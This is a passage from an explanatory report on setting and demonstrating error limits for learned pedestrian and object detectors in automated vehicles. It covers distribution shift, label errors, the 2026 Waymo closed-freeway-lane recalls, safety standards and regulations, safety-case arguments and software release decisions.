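A very low limit on the miss rate also requires many images. For the range to miss the true value at most once in 5,000 cases, the developers need at least 4,999 images, and even then the guarantee holds only on average over many possible sets of images. The range from any one set has a 37% chance of missing more often than the limit allows. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 15,000 images, as many as the failure-free test of the aircraft braking aid.

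Researchers have several remedies for data that are not exchangeable. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes one by Tibshirani and colleagues, which weights each calibration error as in reweighting. This restores the guarantee if the mix of inputs has changed but the relation between input and truth has not, and if the weights are known, though in practice developers have to estimate them.

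Barber and colleagues instead calculated how much of the guarantee can be lost, using the total variation distance. This is the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. In the day-and-night example, the distance is at most 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, so the guarantee could fall from 99% to 64%. The actual figure was 92%, so such a bound can be far below the true value.

Other methods address particular kinds of change. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) lists methods for data that arrive in sequence, for classes that become more or less common but still look the same, and for protecting against a range of possible changes. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) mentions localised methods, which calibrate each prediction on similar inputs, so calibration for a night image would rely mainly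 on other night images.

If developers have no labelled data from use, they can use the network's own answers as provisional labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) tested a version of this on three collections of small images. It reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. A larger set may contain both "pedestrian" and "empty road", so a car that brakes whenever the set includes "pedestrian" would brake more often when nobody is there.

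The loss of coverage can be severe and hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight business prediction tasks before and after the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted supply chains. The prediction sets were supposed to contain the true answer 90% of the time. Depending on the task, they did so 84% to almost 100% of the time in data from the calibration period, and 12% to 100% of the time in later data. Standard tests detected a change in the data for all eight tasks, but the size of that change was almost useless for predicting how much coverage was lost.

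Lee found that heavy reliance on a single input variable was a better warning sign. It worked well for one family of decision-tree models but poorly for a neural network, so it is unlikely to help with a camera-based detector.

### How wrong labels limit what a test can show

All these methods compare the component's output with a label that somebody has declared to be true. Let p be the component's true error rate and q the share of wrong labels. For a yes-or-no question, if the two kinds of error are independent, then:

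measured error rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If the component is wrong once in 5,000 cases (0.02%) and 0.1% of the test labels are wrong, the measured error rate is 0.12%, six times the true one. Even a perfect component would have a measured error rate of 0.1%, so without further checks, a test with these labels can't demonstrate a lower rate.

Testers can lower this floor by having people re-examine every case in which the component and the label disagree. In 100,000 cases there would be about 120 disagreements, which would take a day to review. The check does not reveal cases in which both are wrong. Suppose annotators overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, mostly small or half-hidden figures, and the detector misses half of those too. One pedestrian in 2,000 is then missing from both the labels and the detections. These misses are not counted as errors in the test, but their rate alone is 100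 times the shuttle's limit of one in 200,000.

Wrong labels are common in published data. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large image collection. Correcting them could change which of two networks scored higher.

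*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) divides label errors in object detection into missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong classes. In KITTI, a collection of street recordings, most label errors concerned small objects. These errors matter less at low speed, since small objects are often far away, but they are a serious problem for a fast vehicle that must detect people early. The paper adds that no list of label errors is definitive, because the number depends on how strictly checkers define an error. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) calls perfect labelling "an elusive goal" and warns that poor labels can make a network look better or worse than it is.

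A developer with a very low error limit therefore needs labels from a source that fails for different reasons, such as a high-resolution lidar that the car doesn't carry. The developer also has to measure how often that source is wrong.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly entered freeway lanes closed for construction, while the company's crash statistics remained far better than those of human drivers. Waymo described the first two groups of incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Details of the later ones come from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper article on the November recall filing.

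| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps. Waymo restricts freeway driving. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software. Freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June. |
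| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents with closed lanes. Waymo tightens its operating limits on 6 November. |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides nationwide. |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. |

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. In one incident the DMV cited, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, with no construction involved. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV stressed that the November incidents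 came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. Waymo must now show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it announced the recall.

Waymo's overall crash rate could hardly have revealed this problem. By June its cars had been in about 182 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the human benchmark. If each of the 13 entries in April and May had led to an additional injury crash, the reduction would still have been 81%. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't cover freeway driving.

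Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The company reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn entries. Even if those entries were independent, 11 without injury would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of injury as high as 24% per entry. They were probably not independent, since the cars share their software. The 13 spring entries happened on only three days.

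The recall report doesn't state how many closures the cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate an error rate per closure from it. It also doesn't compare the cars' errors with how often human drivers enter closed lanes. A regulator would need both figures to set a numerical limit for this condition. The DMV could act without them because the failure had recurred after a fix.

NHTSA lists two possible causes for the May entries. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, a perfect detector would not have helped. Another recall from May, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane and slowed but did not stop.

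### Indicators that warn before harm

California could act before anyone was reported hurt because it counted entries into closed lanes instead of injuries. The same percentage increase can be detected sooner in a common event than in a rare one. Suppose a fleet detects pedestrians too late 200 times a month, and one in 1,000 of these late detections leads to a collision. If an update makes both 30% more frequent, late detections rise to 260 a month, which is more than four standard deviations above normal and noticeable within a month. Collisions rise from 0.2 to 0.26 a month, an increase that would take about 18 years to distinguish from chance.

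Several such indicators are available to an operator:

- **The mix of conditions.** Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating how often each kind of input occurs while the system is running, with a separate test for sudden changes. This requires no labels. If the share of night driving doubles, the operator can reweight the old results immediately.
- **Predictions that later prove wrong.** The National Academies note that the true path of a car or pedestrian is known a few seconds after the system predicts it. Someone whom the detector first reports at 15 metres was usually also in view at 30, so the operator can count late detections automatically. Anyone the detector never reports does not appear in this count.
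- **Traffic violations and near misses.** Examples include entering a closed lane, passing a stopped school bus and braking hard.
- **Interventions by people.** California publishes yearly figures on how often safety drivers take control of test vehicles. The latest cover more than 9 million miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Safety drivers differ in how early they step in, and a driverless car has no such driver.

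An indicator is reliable only while its relation to harm stays the same. An update could reduce the total number of late detections but increase the danger, if it caused more of them for people stepping out from behind vans. An alarm about changed inputs is only a reason to investigate, since Lee found that such alarms did not distinguish harmless changes from disastrous ones. The operator should respond by labelling a fresh sample from the new conditions and measuring the error rate again.

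### When the model is retrained

Repeating the whole test after retraining is safest, but a company that updates its software every few weeks can't repeat a test that takes months.

A cheaper method is to run both versions on the same recordings and have people check only the cases in which they disagree. Suppose the old version is known to miss 500 pedestrians in a million. On a million recorded pedestrians, the two versions disagree about 400. The new version finds 250 whom the old one missed, and misses 150 whom the old one found:

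new miss rate = (500 − 250 + 150) ÷ 1,000,000 = 400 in a million

The other 999,600 pedestrians need no new labels, because both versions were right about them or both were wrong. The 150 new misses still matter even though the total has fallen. If 120 of them are wheelchair users, the update has made the shuttle more dangerous for that group. The comparison also covers only recorded situations, and any error in the old version's rate carries over to the estimate for the new one.

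Developers can also carry over their confidence in the old version, reduced by their doubt about the update. If they are 95% confident that the old version met its limit, and 90% confident that the update did not push it over the limit, they can be at least 85% confident that the new version meets it (1 − 0.05 − 0.10). Without fresh tests, this minimum falls with every update. Starting from 95%, it would drop to 75% after ten updates, even if developers were 98% confident in each one.

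A fix for one failure needs its own test, on cases that the developers did not use for retraining. If they retrain a network on the closures where it failed and then test it on those same closures, success shows only that it has learned those examples. Later closures may differ from those examples. In the spring incidents, the Phoenix cars drove past signs on ramps and the Bay Area cars drove between cones, while the autumn closures also involved patrol cars and construction vehicles.

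Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. In December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they stopped for a bus but could drive on while its red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update had failed to fix the problem, and The Straits Times reported that most of the violations had happened after the update. Retraining did not fully solve the problem in Lee's study either. It raised coverage by 19 percentage points, recovering only part of the loss, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

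## What do standards and regulators ask for, and how is the case argued?

Standards and regulations rarely set a numerical error limit for deciding whether a repaired detector can go back on the road. Most leave the developer to choose a limit, justify it and provide enough evidence that the component meets it.

| Text | What the developer must do about errors | Number given |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Set an acceptance criterion for harm and a validation target for tests | None |
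| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Derive requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's, and argue that it meets them | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (AI in any safety function) | Nothing binding, since it is a technical report | None |
| EASA's machine-learning guidance | Set performance measures and bound the gap between tests and use | None for the component |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 (aviation) | Follow a development process for learned components | None |
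| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Test against thresholds fixed in advance, and declare the accuracy | None |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Set an acceptance criterion | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for the whole vehicle, as an indication |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Show at least the safety of a competent and careful driver | None |

### What the standards leave open

Under ISO 21448, the developer sets two figures. The acceptance criterion limits harm, for example collisions per hour. The validation target is a test result that would show the criterion is met, such as a number of hours without dangerous braking. The standard also separates known dangerous situations from undiscovered ones. Developers can test the known situations individually, but they can only argue from long drives and deliberate searches that few undiscovered ones remain.

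ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to learned components. Hawkins's requirement that a network detect stop signs in 95% of frames illustrates how to apply it, and another team with a different car would arrive at a different figure.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards cover the first class but leave gaps in the other two. Engineers can name extra methods to make up for the gaps in the second class but not in the third. A pedestrian detector's class therefore depends on whether engineers can name convincing methods, not on its error rate. The designated successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

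In aviation, the limits set by severity still apply to the aircraft's functions. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning adds objectives for the learned part, including a quantified bound on how much worse it may perform in use than on test data. The applicant proposes the bound. SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write aviation standards, have drafted a joint process standard in the tradition of DO-178C. An applicant who follows it still needs a derivation like Pai's to find out how many signs the network may miss.

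Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Fixing the threshold beforehand stops a provider from choosing one that the system happens to meet, but little besides the general duty to keep the residual risk acceptable stops it from choosing a lenient one. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the two articles won't apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, though the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for those sectors.

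### The UN regulation and the careful driver

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules voted for two texts on automated driving that share a technical basis. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan, South Korea and the EU's members, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that the United States, China, Canada and others may turn into national rules.

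On 30 July the United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft of the binding text, Regulation No. 185. The vote did not bring it into force, but it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of those governments object within six months. That timing fits the January 2027 start reported in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

Manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. They must run a safety management system, validate their simulations, record driving data and monitor vehicles in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft quoted in The Japan News' *U.N. Plans to Set Safety Regulation Standards on Automated Driving* (2026) requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".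 Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found only qualitative requirements in the January draft of the template, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Japan's representative told the forum in March that both texts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

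Careful driving can be defined in numbers. An earlier UN regulation, No. 157 of 2021, covers automated driving on motorways and similar roads. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes how the regulation uses models of a driver to separate the collisions a system is expected to avoid from those nobody could prevent.

Suppose a model driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² (the figures are invented). At 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, this driver travels 10 metres before braking and 7.1 metres while braking. The collision is therefore preventable if a child steps out 20 metres ahead, but not at 15 metres. An automated car that brakes equally hard half a second after detecting the child stops within 12.1 metres. In the 20-metre case, its detector has 7.9 metres, or 0.79 seconds, to find the child, which is about seven images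 at ten images a second.

The model sets a deadline for detection but no permitted rate of missing it. Taken literally, it would require the car to avoid every preventable collision, which no learned detector can guarantee. A manufacturer who needs an error rate has to add another benchmark, such as how often careful drivers actually fail.

A proposal for the guidance that accompanies the regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose a reference driver, a set of required behaviours or a combination, and would require them to explain their choice. No approach would be presumed better than another. The decision matters a great deal, because the choice of human driver alone changed the limit by up to 40% in the earlier example of a town. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles Statement of Safety Principles* (2026), a consultation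 document, treats careful and competent behaviour separately from safety outcomes. That seems wise, because a car can behave correctly in every tested situation and still crash too often.

Much of the detail is still unsettled. In documents from autumn 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), British officials point out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment rule, and vice versa. Japan has proposed identifying which provisions need to change for end-to-end systems, where a single network does all the driving. British officials also discuss approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres. Approval would then apply more directly to the learned component, and suppliers would avoid repeated assessments. But the officials warn that the requirements are hard to split and that it might be unclear who is legally responsible.

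Monitoring may bring numerical measures back into regulation. The European Commission tested possible safety indicators on recorded drives that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means the indicator would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful for comparing fleets but not for judging a single drive, because normal drives vastly outnumber crashes and most alarms would be false.

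The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving. US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley notes, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A safety case fits this arrangement poorly, because its value depends on someone outside the company reading it critically. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety cases, work zones and encounters with emergency responders.

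### From the top claim to the evidence

A safety case begins with a claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers divide this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly, and they note assumptions beside the steps that depend on them. An error limit sits in the middle of this argument, below the claims about why it is strict enough and above the claims that the component meets it.

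AMLAS, the method by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, takes a developer through this work in six stages:

1. **Scope.** Describe the system and its surroundings, and which part of its safety depends on the learned component.
2. **Requirements.** Turn that part into measurable limits on performance and robustness.
3. **Data.** Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** Justify the choice of model and how the team trained it.
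5. **Verification.** Show that the model meets the limits on data that the training team has not used.
6. **Deployment.** Check the component inside the system, including how the system copes with its errors.

The acceptable error rate enters the argument at the second of AMLAS's six stages. AMLAS provides argument patterns for each stage but no error limits, so the argument in the last four stages can be well structured even if the rate was poorly derived in the first two.

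Kläs and colleagues divide the top claim into two: that the component meets a numerical target with a stated confidence, and that the developer has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Neither is enough alone. A traffic-sign network that misreads one stop sign in 200 would satisfy the second claim if nobody could build a better one at reasonable cost, but the car would regularly drive through junctions without stopping. A network could also meet its target even though a cheap change would halve its errors.

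The two claims also need different evidence. Training and the analysis of intermediate results help show that the developer has done what is practicable. Only a final test on fresh data can show that the component meets the target.

For the shuttle's pedestrian detector, which may overlook one pedestrian in 200,000, the argument could look like this (the evidence is invented):

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
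|---|---|---|
| **Top claim: the detector's misses cause no unreasonable risk on the town's routes** | Claims 1 and 2 | A route or season outside the stated use |
| **1. It overlooks at most one pedestrian in 200,000** | Claims 1a to 1e | |
| 1a. This limit is strict enough | Fault tree that starts from the vehicle's limit | The people it misses are slower to get clear |
| 1b. It met the limit in the test | 600,000 separate encounters without a miss | Retraining after the test |
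| 1c. The labels are right | Independent lidar, and people who check disagreements | Pedestrians whom the lidar also misses |
| **1d. The test resembles actual use (weakest step)** | Light, weather, distance and age compared with fleet records | A group that the test left out |
| 1e. It keeps meeting the limit | Monthly counts of late detections | A change in what a late detection means |
| **2. Further reduction is not reasonably practicable** | Claims 2a and 2b | |
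| 2a. Better data and models no longer repay their cost | Record of experiments, gains and costs | A cheap method that nobody tried |
| 2b. Misses found in service lead to corrections | Procedure, with examples | Corrections that cause new misses |

Claim 1d is the weakest because leaving even a small group of people out of the test could refute it. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a kind of mobility scooter that the detector misses 1% of the time. That alone causes one miss in 100,000 pedestrians, twice the limit. A test with these users in their natural proportion would include 600 of them and about six misses, which the developer would notice. But if the recording team worked only in streets without them, the test would show no misses. Comparing the test with fleet records on light, weather and age would not reveal the gap, because nobody recorded who was on a scooter.

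Claim 2a needs a rule for when the developer can stop making improvements. Kläs and colleagues suggest tracking what each quality measure achieves and continuing until the gains level off, because nobody has established fixed targets for most of these measures. The British ALARP test can be used to judge whether a further improvement is worth its cost. At its limit, the detector causes 0.02 collisions a year across the 100 shuttles, or 0.004 deaths. If a further set of night images cost £50,000 and removed 2% of the misses, it would prevent 0.0008 deaths over ten years, worth £800 at HSE's 2001 figure. The cost is more than 60 times the benefit, so the developer may stop.

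If 10,000 shuttles use the same detector, the images still cost £50,000 but the benefit rises to £80,000, so the developer has to buy them. Improving a network costs about the same however many vehicles receive the improvement, whereas an extra radar must be bought for each vehicle. For learned components, ALARP therefore becomes stricter as the fleet grows, even if the numerical target doesn't change.

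An argument of this kind is harder to review than a checklist, because assessors must understand the component well enough to judge each step. They also can't defend an approval by showing that every item was completed.

### How much doubt remains?

An assessor may find nothing wrong with any row of the table and still not be convinced. Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), examine the sources of such doubt. They build on earlier work that pairs the safety case with a second argument about how far the case can be trusted. This confidence argument covers the context (are the stated operating conditions right?), the evidence (is the test sound?) and the inferences (does the claim follow?).

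They also use a scale of uncertainty from economics. At its lower levels, the doubt is about chance, and testers can express it as a confidence interval and reduce it with more images. Higher up, the doubt is about whether the evidence is complete, as with the missing scooters. More images of the same kind don't reduce this doubt, which can be severe even when the confidence interval is very narrow. At the highest of the four levels described, nobody understands the system and its surroundings well enough to make a reliable numerical statement, and only qualitative judgement remains.

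Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, is one way to express such doubt. An opinion about a claim consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief that it is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. Someone who knows nothing has an uncertainty of 1, while someone with strong evidence on both sides may have a belief and a disbelief of almost 0.5 each. An ordinary probability would be 50% in both cases, so it would not distinguish them.

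If r observations support a claim and s contradict it, a common rule gives:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Suppose developers claimed in eight earlier projects that their test data resembled actual use, and service records later confirmed this six times and refuted it twice. An assessor with no other information has a belief of 0.6 in claim 1d, a disbelief of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.2. More experience in the same proportion, with 60 confirmations and 20 refutations, would reduce the uncertainty to 0.02 but raise the disbelief to 0.24.

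The limit is shown only if the test result, the labels and the resemblance to use all hold. In the simplest version of the method, and if the doubts are independent, the assessor multiplies the three beliefs. The combined disbelief is the chance that at least one claim fails, 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃), and the rest is uncertainty:

| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
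| 1b. Met the limit in the test | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1c. Labels are right | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1d. Test resembles use | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **All three** | **0.51** | **0.22** | **0.27** |

A much longer test might raise the belief in claim 1b to 0.99, which would bring the combined belief to 0.53. Raising the belief in claim 1d to 0.90 instead would bring the combined belief to 0.77, so the developer should spend the money on recording in new places rather than on more recording in the old ones.

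The method is best used for this comparison. The absolute figure of 0.51 means much less. As Burton and Herd point out about numerical confidence methods generally, the inputs are uncertain and subjective. The result also depends on how finely the writers divide the argument. Three steps with a belief of 0.95 each give a combined belief of 0.86, and twenty give 0.36, so a developer who spells out every assumption looks worse than one who leaves most unstated. No standard specifies how much belief is enough.

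### Do numerical targets help?

Critics have good grounds to object that a numerical target can imply more precision than its inputs support. One of the lane-keeping derivations described earlier allots 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour to perception errors, a figure given to two digits even though other inputs to the argument may be wrong by a factor of ten. A target also covers only the hazards included in the calculation. Waymo's injury rate did not indicate that its cars would drive into closed freeway lanes. A team under pressure may work on the measured number and neglect the hazards it leaves out.

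*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* criticizes the use of total risk as the measure of safety and adds regulatory, legal and ethical considerations. Total risk can fall while one group faces a new danger, as happened when the shuttles shifted risk from passengers to pedestrians.

Defenders reply that evidence about the process can't show that the risk is low. Nobody has measured how much a given review or training method reduces a network's error rate. Testers can report what share of a network's neurons their test images activated, but no experience links any particular share to safety. Burton and Herd observe that when a case mixes numbers with qualitative arguments, it isn't always clear what level of residual risk the case supports. Aviation's long record with DO-178B supports trusting a process, but learned detectors have no comparable record.

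Some defenders of numerical criteria want them to be stricter. In its comments on the EU's draft rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Transport Safety Council asked for acceptance criteria based on recent accidents in the same area and service, and for a level of safety above today's. It warned that criteria based on decades-old national averages could make valet parking more dangerous than it is now.

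The policy debate also covers how manufacturers manage AI development. In October 2026 the Netherlands presented a plan for an AI management system to the UN's experts, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers would control data, training, changes and monitoring through audited procedures, without AI tests for each product or a new approval for every model update. Authorities would not have to repeat long tests after every update, but they would know how a company works without knowing how often its detector fails.

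Removing the numerical target doesn't uncover the unknown hazards that critics rightly worry about. Critics also tend to overlook one advantage of a target, which is that experience can show it hasn't been met. Suppose the shuttles' detector misses three of the first 100,000 pedestrians in service. If its true miss rate were at the limit of one in 200,000, three or more misses would happen only about 1.4% of the time, so the operator has strong grounds to withdraw the claim that the detector meets the limit. Those three misses would not refute a claim that the developer followed a careful process.

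Numbers deserve less trust when no realistic amount of experience could show them to be wrong. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a learned component reflects the assumptions in a fault tree, so critics have a much stronger case there for examining the design, the data and the search for unknown hazards. The two-claim structure accommodates both sides reasonably well, as long as the assessor doesn't let a strong record on one claim make up for a failure on the other.

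### How a developer approves a release

Developers have to decide whether to approve each new software version. In guidelines published in 2025, Waymo treats this decision as an assessment of the residual risk of deploying a particular candidate. The company judges a candidate on several criteria, including predicted collision risk, performance in collision-avoidance tests, cybersecurity and safety in the field. The criteria are not a list of passing scores. Waymo wrote them so that other developers could use them with different technology, but warns that they depend on sound safety management in the rest of the company.

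A small example shows why separate criteria matter (all the figures are invented):

| Criterion | Limit | Current version | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted injury crashes per million miles | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Preventable collisions avoided in simulation | at least 98% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Entries into closed lanes per 1,000 closures | 1 | 0.8 | 3 |

A company that looked only at predicted crashes would release the candidate, which should cause about a tenth fewer injuries. Under separate limits, the candidate fails because of the closed lanes. The company can then repair it, or release it only for streets where such closures don't occur. Keeping the current version would lead to about 0.7 more injury crashes over ten million miles than releasing the candidate. The people who decide should compare that figure with the risk from the closures and record the reasons for their choice.

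The third row is there only because someone thought to count entries into closed lanes. Before the first such incident, a company might not have had this criterion, and the candidate would have passed. The company also sets the limits, and it earns money from each release. California's ban took one of these decisions away from Waymo, which can still approve new software but must satisfy the DMV before using it on the state's freeways.
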